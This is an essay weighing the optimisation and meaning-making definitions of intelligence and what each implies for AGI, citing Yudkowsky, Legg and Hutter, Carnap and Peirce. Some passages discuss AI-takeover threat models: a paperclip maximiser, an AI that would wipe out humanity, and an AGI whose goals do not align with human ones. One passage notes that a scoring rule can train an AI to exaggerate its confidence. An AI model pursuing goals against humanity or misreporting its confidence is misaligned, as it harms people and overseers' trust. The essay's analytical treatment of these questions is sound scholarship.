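# Is intelligence the pursuit of goals or the giving of meaning? Two definitions and what follows for artificial general intelligence

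## What a definition of intelligence is for, and how to compare two of them

Intelligence is the general name for abilities such as learning, reasoning, understanding and solving problems. The word first described people. Researchers now also apply it to animals, groups and machines, and they have never agreed on a definition that covers all of these. The disagreement has become more pressing because AI companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do the full range of intellectual work that humans do. What goals would such a machine have, and would it come to see that some goals are not worth pursuing? The answers depend mostly on facts about machines, but also on what the speaker means by "intelligence".

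Two definitions lead to quite different expectations. According to the optimisation definition, a system is intelligent in so far as it steers the world efficiently towards its goals across many kinds of situation. Eliezer Yudkowsky's phrase for this, "efficient cross-domain optimization", is the best-known version in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. According to the meaning definition, intelligence is the ability to make symbols and to give information a meaning. The online essay *a semiotic critique of the orthogonality thesis*, for instance, measures it by how many levels of signs about other signs an agent can create and hold in memory. (The orthogonality thesis is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, a final goal being one that a system pursues for its own sake.)

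The two definitions usually count the same people and animals as intelligent. They give different results for Bostrom's imaginary paperclip maker, a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which is extremely good at it. Under the optimisation definition, this is a highly intelligent machine with a silly goal. Under the meaning definition, the description is barely coherent, because a machine that could model factories, markets and human opponents would connect "paperclip" with all of that knowledge, and its goal would no longer be the simple one it started with. A machine that did keep the simple goal would be less intelligent for it.

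### Seventy-one definitions

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered 71 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional bodies, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Ten of the AI researchers' definitions mention goals or ends, and none mentions understanding. John McCarthy, a founder of the field, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Of the 18 definitions from reference works and professional bodies, 12 mention understanding, comprehension or abstract thought, and none mentions goals. Random House and Wiktionary list meanings among the things an intelligent mind grasps.

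The psychologists' definitions differ in whether they mention abstraction, goals or both. L. M. Terman defined intelligence as the ability to think abstractly, and W. Freeman's definition includes the effective use of concepts and symbols. J. P. Das wrote of planning one's behaviour "with an end in view", and Robert Sternberg of skill in getting whatever one wants out of life. Drever and Stoddard each included both abstraction and an objective.

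These counts are only suggestive. Legg and Hutter point out that many dictionaries take their definitions from other dictionaries, and the AI researchers were describing something they hoped to build, which gave them a reason to prefer a description in terms of performance. Later writers have not agreed on a definition either. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) lists four traits instead of giving a one-sentence definition. They include motivation, which fits the definition based on goals, and the ability to understand causes, which fits the one based on meaning.

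Legg and Hutter thought that a single definition was possible, and proposed that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They added that understanding is implicit in this definition because it helps an agent succeed, which makes understanding a means to achieving goals. The semiotic essay reverses this dependence, arguing that an agent must be able to make signs of a certain complexity before it can have a final goal.

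Yudkowsky (2008), in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, was blunter about the same collection, dismissing the dictionaries' and psychologists' entries as "mere black boxes containing human parts". This is a fair criticism of "the ability to understand", which explains one human ability by another and so doesn't help an engineer. It is less fair to Das and Sternberg, whose definitions are rather close to Yudkowsky's own.

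### Carnap's four tests

In 1950 the philosopher of science Rudolf Carnap addressed a similar confusion over the word "probability" with a method he called explication, which replaces a vague everyday concept with an exact and useful one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives the example of "planet", which had no binding definition until the International Astronomical Union voted for one in 2006 and Pluto lost its status. Carnap held that an explication can only be judged more or less satisfactory than its rivals, not right or wrong, because the old concept is too vague for anything to match it exactly.

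Carnap's own example was "fish". In older usage, a fish was roughly any animal that lives in the sea, including whales and seals. Zoologists replaced this with a narrower concept, which Carnap called *Piscis*, that excludes sea mammals. People can still use the new concept in most of the places where they used the old one, and it is far more useful in zoology.

Carnap proposed four tests of a good replacement: similarity to ordinary use, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Pei Wang applied them to intelligence in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), as did Joseph Chen in *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026).

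A definition should be similar to ordinary use, though Carnap allowed considerable differences. This requirement still excludes Chen's example of defining intelligence as the time taken to run 100 metres, which is simple and exact but isn't what people mean by the word. Wang says a definition must count ordinary humans as intelligent and allow for nonhuman minds, but must not be so broad that it includes a program for sorting lists.

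Exactness means that the rules for using the new concept are clear enough to connect it with the rest of science, as physicists connected temperature with the motion of molecules. Wang therefore objects to definitions in terms of "mind", "thinking" or "cognition" unless someone defines those first. Chen makes the same objection to the Cambridge Dictionary's "ability to understand and learn well". The meaning definition has to explain "understand", because the meaning of that word is unsettled. *Machine understanding*, by Huili Chen, Grimm and colleagues, still treats what AI systems understand as an open question.

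A concept is fruitful if it appears in many general statements, such as scientific laws. Carnap thought that numerical concepts are usually more fruitful than concepts that only rank things, and that those are usually more fruitful than concepts that only sort things into classes. But he knew of psychological tests whose exact scores turned out to be connected with nothing else, and psychologists dropped them. Wang also asks whether someone building an AI system could use a definition to decide what to reproduce and what to ignore, and Chen asks whether anybody could test it. Simplicity comes last, and for Carnap it matters mainly when choosing between concepts that are about equally fruitful.

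Yudkowsky's criteria overlap with Carnap's. He wants a quantity rather than a yes or no, a standard that is not tied to humans, and a result not too far from "that impressive thingy we humans sometimes do". He admits that nobody can compute his measure on a real-world problem, which counts against it if testability matters as much as Chen thinks.

Wang rates Legg and Hutter's goal-based definition highly for exactness and simplicity but lower for similarity and fruitfulness, mainly because their formal model assumes unlimited computing power. Most people would not call it intelligent to try every possibility and pick the best. Yudkowsky's definition avoids part of this criticism because it includes the word "efficient".

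Chen scores six definitions and reaches a similar verdict on the one that equates intelligence with maximising reward. It is among the simplest, but a laundry robot that dirtied clean clothes to wash them again would score very well under it, and ordinary speakers would hesitate to call that robot clever. It is also hard to test, because nobody knows how to put a person's inner rewards and a machine's on one scale. Chen also objects that the definition overrates greedy agents, such as a child who takes one marshmallow now when waiting would bring more. This objection looks weaker, because the greedy child scores worse if one counts the total at the end. Chen replies that a good total may come from luck rather than foresight, which is true of a single trial but much less so of a hundred.

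The tests do not settle which definition is best. Wang favours defining intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Chen finds definitions by adaptation too broad, since tardigrades (tiny animals that survive freezing) adapt extremely well, and prefers to combine accurate prediction with the ability to benefit from it. Wang had warned that people who agree on which tests are relevant would weigh them differently. Neither writer scores a definition based on signs. As a first guess, the meaning definition would do well on similarity, given what the dictionaries contain, but have difficulty with exactness.

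### One concept or two

Carnap's work on probability also showed that rival definitions can describe different concepts, which the four tests do not mention. His colleagues kept attacking one another's definitions. In Chen's account, Carnap found that they were trying to sharpen two different everyday concepts. One was the degree to which evidence supports a claim, and the other was how often something happens in the long run. He named them probability1 and probability2, and concluded that no broader concept covers both.

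"Intelligence" may be another such word. If so, the optimisation definition and the meaning definition don't compete, and each could be a good explication of its own concept. The split between the AI researchers and the dictionaries suggests this. People have rarely needed to separate the two concepts, because in human beings the ability to get things done by thinking and the ability to understand things mostly occur together. Wang makes the related point that psychologists define intelligence to tell people apart, so they have no reason to mention what all people share. A definition made for that purpose can go wrong when applied to a computer.

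However, Drever and Stoddard put both ideas into one definition with no apparent difficulty. If one ability proved impossible without the other, that would be a good reason to keep a single word for both.

The philosopher Peter Strawson had a more general objection to explication. He argued that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem about the everyday concept. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that scholars still discuss this objection. It has some force here, because a person who asks whether a machine could be intelligent, and means whether it could understand anything, learns little from hearing that it is good at reaching goals. The objection doesn't affect a person who only wants to know what the machine will be able to do.

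### Dropping the word

Many people who write about AI see little point in debating definitions, because two speakers who notice that they use a word differently can stop using it. *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”*, a chapter of an online book about AI, illustrates this with the puzzle of a tree that falls in a forest where nobody hears it. Albert says the tree makes a sound, meaning vibrations in the air, and Barry says it does not, meaning an experience in somebody's brain. Once they explain what they mean, they have nothing left to argue about. The chapter then replaces "intelligence" with "efficient cross-domain optimization", so that readers' own definitions of intelligence cannot affect the argument.

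*Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns of superhuman AI, is even less strict about definitions. It notes that humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in chemistry over the last thirty years and chimpanzees have won none. Something accounts for the difference, and we can call it "intelligence" before anyone understands it, much as a forest fire can burn people who know no chemistry.

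This seems right as far as danger is concerned. If a machine can do world-class science at a thousand times human speed, the effects do not depend on what anyone calls it. But some of the original disagreement may remain after the word is dropped. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes disputes about words from disputes about the subject itself. A rough check is whether the parties would still disagree once they had agreed on what the words mean. The dispute over whether Pluto is a planet ends when people agree on what "planet" means, but they can agree on what "killed" means and still disagree about whether Oswald killed Kennedy.

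The dispute over the paperclip maker is partly an Oswald case, because the two sides would still contradict each other without the word "intelligence". One side holds that a machine could become extremely good at steering the world and still want only paperclips, while the other holds that no machine could get that good without its understanding of its goal changing along the way.

Writers who replace the word also tend to return to it. *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"* keeps "intelligence" because it is shorter, and asks readers to substitute the longer phrase. Readers may manage this for a page or two, but then someone used to the dictionary sense will find it natural to think that a more intelligent AGI would also be wiser about what to want, while someone used to the AI researchers' sense will find it natural to think that it would get more of whatever it already wanted. Neither conclusion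 follows from a definition. Wang gives a similar example with "superintelligence", meaning intelligence far above the human level. If intelligence is the set of problems that a system can solve, machines will almost inevitably overtake people. If it is a set of principles of thought, a machine built on those principles might be more powerful than its builders, but they would still understand how it thinks, and "superintelligence" may then mean nothing.

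### Goals, symbols and two kinds of meaning

If we replace the word "intelligence" with a definition, we then have to explain the words in that definition. A goal is a state of the world that an agent tries to reach, and Thórisson and Talevi (2024), in *A Theory of Foundational Meaning Generation in Autonomous Systems, Natural and Artificial*, add that the agent may have specified it only in part. Most goals serve some further goal, and final goals are the ones that do not. The semiotic essay treats a goal as an idea stored inside the agent, whereas Yudkowsky wants to be able to infer it from the agent's behavior.

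A sign is something that stands for something else, such as a word, a dial reading or an internal state of a machine. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) defines a symbol, which is one kind of sign, as a pattern that expresses meaning without being meaningful in itself. A symbol gets its meaning through grounding, which *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* describes as a consistent link between the symbol and something outside the system of symbols.

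"Meaning" has two easily confused senses. Semantic meaning is the content of a sentence or symbol, and foundational meaning is the significance of a piece of information to a particular agent in a particular situation. If a parrot says it is going to hurt you, you understand the threat but feel no fear, because to you the event is only a parrot making an empty threat. Thórisson and Talevi hold that foundational meaning always involves the agent's active goals, so anyone who defines intelligence as the giving of meaning in this sense cannot leave goals out.

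## Intelligence as efficient pursuit of goals

In 2002, before he adopted the optimisation definition, Yudkowsky drafted "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", a chapter that explained the human mind as a series of levels, from the senses up through concepts and thoughts to deliberation. Concepts played a large part in that account, which puts it fairly close to the meaning definition. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he explains how he moved away from that account.

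A reader, Emil Gilliam, remarked that Yudkowsky's picture of AI looked a lot like his picture of human beings. Yudkowsky answered that a completely alien design might be possible but that engineers could not understand it well enough to build it. He later saw this as an excuse, because people who understand how something works can usually rebuild it in another form. Someone who understands flight, for example, knows that a flying machine doesn't need feathers.

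Yudkowsky changed his mind because of a science-fiction story he was trying to write. Its plot involved a physical effect, something like what he elsewhere calls an Outcome Pump, which forces a certain outcome to happen without thinking or evolving. If C has to happen, then so does B, which leads to C, and so does A, which leads to B. Until then he had compared human intelligence with natural selection and treated them as opposites. Now that he had a third example, he looked for what all three had in common and arrived at the idea of an optimisation process, one that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

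Many AI researchers had already defined intelligence as achieving goals. Yudkowsky thinks this isn't quite the same as defining it as squeezing the future, because "goal" is a word about minds, and people who hear it imagine somebody wanting something. They then naturally wonder whether a machine might notice that some goals are better than others, or realise that its programmers meant something else. Nobody would wonder this about an Outcome Pump. The argument is a fair warning about the word, but it shows only that some things that squeeze the future never reconsider what they are doing, whereas human beings squeeze the future and do reconsider.

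The new idea also changed what Yudkowsky expected of machines. He now pictured a system with a model that links possible actions to outcomes, and a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the system prefers. The system would steer towards outcomes with high numbers, whatever utility function its builders put in. He concluded that an AI he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

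### Optimisation power in bits

The following month, Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposed a way to quantify the squeezing. The calculation uses the system's own ranking of outcomes and how likely each outcome would be if nothing were optimising. In the simplest case, all outcomes are equally likely and one can count them.

First, count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the system achieved, including that one. Then divide by the total number of outcomes, which gives the chance that a random pick would have done as well or better. Finally, take the logarithm of this fraction to base 2 and drop the minus sign:

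optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

Suppose a delivery robot has 1,024 equally likely routes and finds the fourth best by its own ranking. Four routes, including that one, are at least as good, so a random choice would do as well with probability 4/1,024, or 1/256. Since 256 is 2 to the eighth power, the robot has exerted 8 bits of optimisation power. The best route would have given 10 bits, the most this problem allows, and the worst would have given none. Each extra bit halves the probability of doing as well by chance. A one-in-a-million outcome comes to about 20 bits, and a one-in-a-trillion outcome to about 40. The measure uses a logarithm because most real achievements are far less likely than that. For example, shuffling the letters of a book a trillion times would not produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

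The system's own preferences determine the ranking, so a robot that preferred slow routes and found the fourth slowest would also get 8 bits. The measure uses only the order of the outcomes, so the score is the same whether the best route is a minute or a day faster than the fourth best, although Yudkowsky adds that one could rate plans by their expected utility if one knew the utility function.

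An obvious worry is that one could choose the ranking afterwards to fit whatever happened. Any string of 30 coin flips would then be a 30-bit success for a mind that wanted exactly that string. Yudkowsky answers that describing something as a mind is useful only if it lets us predict later events more briefly than we could otherwise, counting the bits needed to state the goal. A goal that takes 30 bits to write down and explains 30 bits of coin flips saves nothing. Saying that a two-headed coin wants to land heads doesn't help either, because "it always lands heads" is shorter. Talk of goals becomes useful when we can foresee where a system will end up but can't predict the steps it will take, which is roughly the position of an ordinary player facing a chess champion.

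Commenters on the essay found other difficulties. One compared the measure to a common mistake in statistics. If we know that any optimiser present would manage at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. This seems correct, so the number of bits can't serve as evidence by itself. In the delivery example, a random pick also earns about 1.4 bits on average, so one good result may mean little.

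Another commenter complained that the measure ignores how many attempts a system made and depends mostly on the size of the problem. A third imagined two landscapes of equal size, one with a single hill and the other with many, and thought that finding the highest peak among many was the greater feat. The measure gives both searches the same number of bits. Yudkowsky replied that the same problem may be hard for one mind and trivial for another, and that he was measuring only how small a target the system hit. For the same reason, he separates optimisation power from how impressive an achievement looks to people. Humans find many solutions so easily that they don't notice they have solved anything, which he thinks is partly why people kept saying that AI had made no progress.

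### Breadth and efficiency

Optimisation power alone isn't intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could exert many bits of optimisation power on a chessboard but none anywhere else. Yudkowsky therefore requires a system to optimise across many domains. A tiger, in one of his examples, can chase a person very well but can't defend itself against poisoned meat, because it can't think about poisoning. Yudkowsky gives no formula for breadth, and it is hard to see how to count domains, since chess could be one domain or its openings and endgames could be two.

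The other addition is efficiency. Yudkowsky's *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (28 October 2008) proposes dividing optimisation power by the resources the system needed, or by the optimisation that had already gone into making it. Otherwise a rich person would count as more intelligent just because they could buy better outcomes. Yudkowsky had heard a senior AI researcher suggest measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory input. This reminded him of the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that programmers should regard lines of code as lines spent, not lines produced. Memory and processing power are likewise resources a system uses, and a system that gets the same result with less of them is more intelligent.

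The division is hard to carry out. The economist Robin Hanson objected that time, energy, memory and money do not add up to a single quantity of resources. He preferred to ask how output on a given task changes when one input changes, as economists do with factories. Yudkowsky replied that creative intelligence often does away with the intermediate tasks that this analysis assumes. That is a reasonable objection to the factory approach, but it doesn't provide a common unit for resources. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* added that something is a resource only if one could have spent it on something else one wants. If so, what counts as a resource depends on the final goal, and it makes little sense to ask how efficiently a system uses everything it has to pursue everything it wants.

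Legg and Hutter leave efficiency out of their definition. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they argue that mentioning limited resources is either superfluous, because every real system has limits, or wrong. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they say, nobody would call it the more intelligent of the two because its brain was smaller. They also would not care if an imaginary machine looked up every answer in a gigantic table, as long as it really did well across a huge range of problems. Under Yudkowsky's definition, the size of the table and the work that went into filling it would count heavily against the machine.

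I think most people would agree about the rat but hesitate over the table, perhaps because they suspect that the table doesn't understand anything.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter provide a way to add up performance over many situations, which Yudkowsky's account lacks. In their setup, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action.

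In their simplest example, somebody tosses two coins repeatedly, and the agent guesses each time how many will land heads. It keeps the coins when it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent notices and changes its guess.

The agent's score is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

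- π (pi) is the agent, treated as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a similar rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect on average in that environment.
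- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the result, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) sets the weight of each environment. Every extra bit of program halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They point out that intelligence tests already reward this preference. A sensible person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

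Averaging over environments also accounts for luck. In another of their examples, a stranger offers you twenty $10 notes, one at a time, and you get each by saying "yes". Unknown to you, the stranger will shoot you if you say "yes" to the thirteenth. A dim person who hasn't noticed the pattern may say "no" at that point and survive, but would do badly in most other games.

The formula ranks simple agents in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random scores very low. Deep Blue also scores low, because it can only play chess, which is a single and rather complex environment. A basic program that keeps a table of which actions brought rewards scores higher than Deep Blue, and higher still if it can remember or plan more than one step. AIXI, a theoretical agent, scores highest. It considers every computable environment, weighs each by its simplicity and by what has happened so far, and picks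 the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, because no program can calculate K in general. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating scores by testing agents on a large sample of environments.

Legg and Hutter say they don't know where humans fall on this scale. They add that a person might not score very high compared with some learning programs, since much of the brain is specialised for handling information from human senses. This possibility is awkward for a definition of intelligence, because the word first described people.

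The formula also differs from Yudkowsky's measure in whose goals count. Yudkowsky uses the system's own ranking of outcomes, whereas Legg and Hutter have the environment give rewards, as an animal trainer gives treats, because one cannot tell a rat or an arbitrary machine what to aim for. Taken literally, the formula would give a poor score to a brilliant paperclip maker that ignored rewards. Legg and Hutter admit that making the goal system a separate part of the model would be more accurate, and say they included it in the environment for convenience.

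### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language or, in the theory, on the reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Any such machine can imitate any other using a fixed translation program, so changing the machine changes K by at most the length of that program, which mathematicians usually regard as harmless. But the formula puts K in an exponent, so a 100-bit translation program could change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 2^100, which is about a 1 followed by 30 zeros. Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that the choice of machine could change which of two agents scored higher.

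*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that for any policy a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores as close to the maximum as one likes. Suppose, for example, that the chosen machine gives 99.9 per cent of the weight to a world where doing nothing on the first move leads to full reward for ever and any other first move leads to no reward at all. An agent that does nothing then scores above 0.999, and an agent that starts in any other way scores below 0.001, however well it does in other worlds. The paper gives a similar example. It also shows that AIXI scores close to zero on some machines, and concludes that the score is "entirely subjective".

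One way to forbid rigged machines might be to allow only simple ones, as Legg and Hutter had suggested. They expected the choice among these to matter little for highly intelligent agents. But nobody has found a natural way to pick the machine. Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily machines imitate each other, and showed that the calculation has no solution. Requiring that machines need few extra bits to imitate each other doesn't help much either, because in one of Leike and Hutter's constructions the rigged machine can run an ordinary machine's programs with only about ten extra bits. Someone would also still have to decide which machine counts as ordinary.

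Another reply, made in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), is that if a predictor has enough prior knowledge, up to the whole of science, its predictions hardly depend on the choice of machine. This works for a predictor that only observes, but an agent that acts can miss the evidence that would correct it. If it starts out convinced that leaving its routine leads to disaster, it never leaves and never learns that it was wrong. Leike and Hutter identify this lack of exploration as the underlying problem.

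Another response is to accept that the score depends on the choice of machine and to make use of this. *Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation* (2013) treats the choice as a convenient way to build in prior knowledge of the world, which reduces the training an agent needs. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) come close to this position in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote. They acknowledge that the choice may matter in practice, and suggest that the remedy may be to train a predictor on as much interesting data as possible. They also say that their use of the score is "not literal" and that one could limit it to tasks of human interest. They use it for the idea of a continuous scale on which AGI lies some way below superintelligence.

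*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, but welcomes the attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions in many environments. I think both judgements are about right. The objection seriously weakens the claim that the formula measures intelligence from no particular point of view. It weakens the informal definition much less, because someone who says which environments matter can still compare agents in them. Yudkowsky's measure requires a similar choice, because the number of bits depends on how likely one thinks each outcome would have been without any optimisation.

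### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the optimisation definition in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, dividing the work of intelligence into predicting the world and steering it. A page on the book's website, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, compares intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine and a hamster in a wheel have little in common inside, but both turn another form of energy into motion. In the same way, intelligence is whatever does the work of predicting and steering. The stock market predicts share prices and the chess program Stockfish steers chessboards, each in a narrow domain.

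The division exists because people can score predictions objectively. Suppose an AI states how likely various things are, and its trainers reward it in proportion to the probability it gave to what happened. If it believes that the sky is 80 per cent likely to be blue, reporting 80 per cent earns it 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average. (The website gives 0.64, which leaves out the second term.) Reporting 100 per cent earns it 0.8 on average, so the AI learns to exaggerate under this rule.

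Rewarding the logarithm of the probability removes the problem. The penalty for giving 0 per cent to something that then happens is infinite, and the AI does best on average by reporting exactly the 80 per cent it believes. Other rules also reward honesty, but the logarithmic rule has the advantage of giving the same total whether one asks about the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground separately or in a single question. AI companies train language models with this rule. Since there is only one reality to predict, two good predictors that start from the same information will tend to agree more as they improve.

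There is no such agreement about where to steer. Two generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally skilled while pursuing opposite outcomes. If Alice likes pepperoni pizza and Bob likes pineapple, ending up with a pineapple pizza means that Alice steered badly and Bob steered well. Some methods of steering are better than others for almost anyone, so a driving instructor can teach people without knowing where they want to go. But the website calls the destination a free parameter, meaning that the rest of the system doesn't determine it. More data and computing power will usually correct an AI's mistaken predictions, but nothing comparable corrects its destination. Yudkowsky and Soares infer from this that an AGI would not come to want what people want just by becoming more capable.

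They support the division by citing a theorem about choices between gambles, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Suppose that somebody can compare any two gambles and that their preferences never run in a circle. Suppose also that no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another, and that mixing the same third gamble into both options never reverses a preference. Then one can give every outcome a number, its utility, such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. The theorem doesn't restrict which outcomes get the high numbers.

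People who break these conditions can lose out by their own standards. Someone who would pay a little to swap an apple for a banana, a banana for a cherry and a cherry for an apple can end up with the original apple and less money. *If Anyone Builds It* uses Aesop's fox, who fails to reach some grapes and decides that they were probably sour, letting what it can get affect what it believes. If the fox later refuses to pay a rabbit a small sum to fetch them, then either it wasted effort by jumping or it is now passing up grapes that are worth the price.

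The theorem gives weaker support than it appears to, because von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities in each gamble as given. Leonard Savage derived both beliefs and utilities from a person's choices in 1954. This is a small correction, since the website also refers to other results of the same kind.

In 2008, Roko raised a bigger difficulty in the comments on *My Naturalistic Awakening*. Roko described a program that only switches a toy world between two states, A and B, forever. The program doesn't maximise any utility function that assigns different numbers to A and B. Someone replied that it does maximise a function that assigns a high number to alternating. Roko answered that if utilities can attach to whole histories, every possible agent maximises something, so we learn nothing by calling an agent a maximiser. Yudkowsky agreed that humans are not utility maximisers but still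 found the description illuminating.

The theorem shows that an efficient agent can be described as having beliefs and a separate set of preferences. It doesn't show that the agent stores them separately, or that its preferences would stay the same as its beliefs improved. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that real AI systems have no cleanly separate parts for predicting and steering, and that good prediction itself takes steering. A scientist who wants to predict the physical world, for example, has to plan experiments and may find halfway through that they need stronger magnets. Whether preferences stay the same as beliefs improve matters more for the orthogonality thesis, and the theorem doesn't answer this because it describes an agent's preferences at only one time.

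I also question how far the scoring rule makes prediction objective. We can use it to compare systems on a given list of questions, but someone has to choose the list. If one system predicts the next frame of a webcam very well and another predicts wars fairly well, we can't give them a common score until someone decides how much each kind of question counts. The choice of reference machine raises the same problem. Prediction is still more objective than steering, because two forecasters who give conflicting answers to the same question can't both be right.

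### Meaning as expectation

The optimisation definition does not mention meaning, but Yudkowsky has a view of what meaning is. In the 2007 essay *Making Beliefs Pay Rent*, he advises people to ask what each of their beliefs leads them to expect. If you know the height of a building and the strength of gravity, you can predict where a clock's second hand will be when you hear a bowling ball dropped from the top hit the ground. A literature student may learn that a certain author is a "post-utopian" and that post-utopians show "colonial alienation", and can then answer quiz questions about the author. But the two phrases are connected only to each other, and neither gives the student any idea of what the author's books will be like.

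Yudkowsky treats his own concepts the same way. According to *Measuring Optimization Power*, the claim that a mind is at work must improve predictive accuracy enough to outweigh its added complexity. *If Anyone Builds It* counts wordless anticipation as prediction, so a person who glances at the window expecting blue or grey rather than black has made a prediction without using any symbols. On this view, symbols are one useful tool among others for forming expectations.

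Legg and Hutter apply a similar test to understanding. They were answering the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a person in a closed room producing perfect replies in Chinese by following written rules, without knowing any Chinese. Since they value understanding only as a means to good performance, they aren't troubled that the room lacks it. If understanding makes no measurable difference, they don't know how to define it.

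This would rule out too much if it were a strict test of meaning, and Yudkowsky does not treat it as one. In *Belief in the Implied Invisible* (2008) he considers a spaceship so far away that no signal from it can ever reach us. It makes sense to believe that the ship still exists because this follows from general laws that we have tested elsewhere, even though the belief will never lead us to expect any particular observation.

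On this view, what Thórisson and Talevi call foundational meaning consists of an expectation and a preference. When a parrot threatens to hurt you, you expect no harm, and you prefer not to be hurt. If a man with a knife said the same words, your preference would stay the same but your expectation would change. An optimiser with good predictions and a utility function has both parts, and Yudkowsky sees no need for a third ingredient that makes information meaningful.

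A word such as "justice" fits least easily. It is a higher-order sign, one that depends on other signs. Like "post-utopian", it is explained mostly through other words, such as "fairness" and "desert". Someone who holds the optimisation definition can say that "justice" partly describes what people will do and approve of, and partly expresses what the speaker wants. For someone who holds the meaning definition, the ability to build and use such words is what makes a mind intelligent.

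## Intelligence as the making of symbols

The meaning definition takes most of its vocabulary from semiotics, the study of signs, and above all from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who worked on the subject from the 1860s until about 1910. *A Perfusion of Signs* quotes one of Peirce's definitions of a sign, "something which stands to somebody for something in some respect or capacity". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce's Theory of Signs* gives the example of a molehill on a lawn. The molehill is a sign and the mole is its object, but Peirce also required a third part, the interpretant, which is roughly the understanding that there is a mole about. The words "to somebody" are important because the molehill would be just a heap of earth to somebody who knew nothing of moles.

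Peirce sorted signs by what connects them with their objects. A portrait is an icon because it resembles the sitter. A molehill is an index because moles cause molehills. The word "mole" is a symbol because only a convention links it with the animal. In his early work Peirce held that all thinking uses signs, that every sign interprets an earlier one, and that each interpretant is a further sign of the same object and so needs an interpretant of its own. The chain of signs then has no beginning or end. By 1903 Peirce had dropped the claim that every sign interprets an earlier one. Anyone who wants to measure intelligence in levels of signs has to drop it too, because counting levels requires a first one.

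Ernst Cassirer, in *An essay on man* (1944), argued that symbols distinguish human beings from other animals. The biologist Johannes von Uexküll had described every animal as having two linked systems, one that receives stimuli and one that reacts to them. Cassirer thought that humans have a third, symbolic system between these two, which includes language, myth, art and religion. Animals mostly respond to a stimulus directly, but thought interrupts and delays a person's response. Cassirer considered "reason" too narrow a word for poetry and ritual, so he proposed replacing the traditional definition of man as the rational animal with *animal symbolicum*, the symbolic animal.

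The boundary was not quite sharp even then. Cassirer reports experiments by J. B. Wolfe in which chimpanzees learned to respond to tokens as they did to the food the tokens stood for. These chimpanzees may still have lacked symbols in the sense of Susanne Langer's *Philosophy in a New Key* (1942), which separates signs that announce a thing from symbols that let us think about it. A dog that hears its owner's name looks around for the owner, while a friend who hears it may ask how the owner is. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon added in *The Symbolic Species* (1997) that symbols refer to the world largely through their relations to one another, so a learner has to grasp a whole system, not just pairs of words and things.

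Umberto Eco's *A Theory of Semiotics* (1976) contributed the idea of a code, a rule that pairs items in one system with items in another, as Morse code pairs dots and dashes with letters. Eco also held that something is a sign only if somebody could use it to lie.

These writers were explaining communication, or what sets humans apart from other animals. The idea that minds with more elaborate signs are more intelligent is a further claim.

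### Levels of signs

Nicolas Villarreal took that step on 3 June 2024 with the semiotic essay, published on *Pre-History of an Encounter*, a blog on AI, theory and political economy. Villarreal's "structural intelligence thesis" is that an agent's intelligence depends on how many levels of signs it can create and hold in memory. The agent must do both, whereas a dictionary holds thousands of words that depend on other words but doesn't create any.

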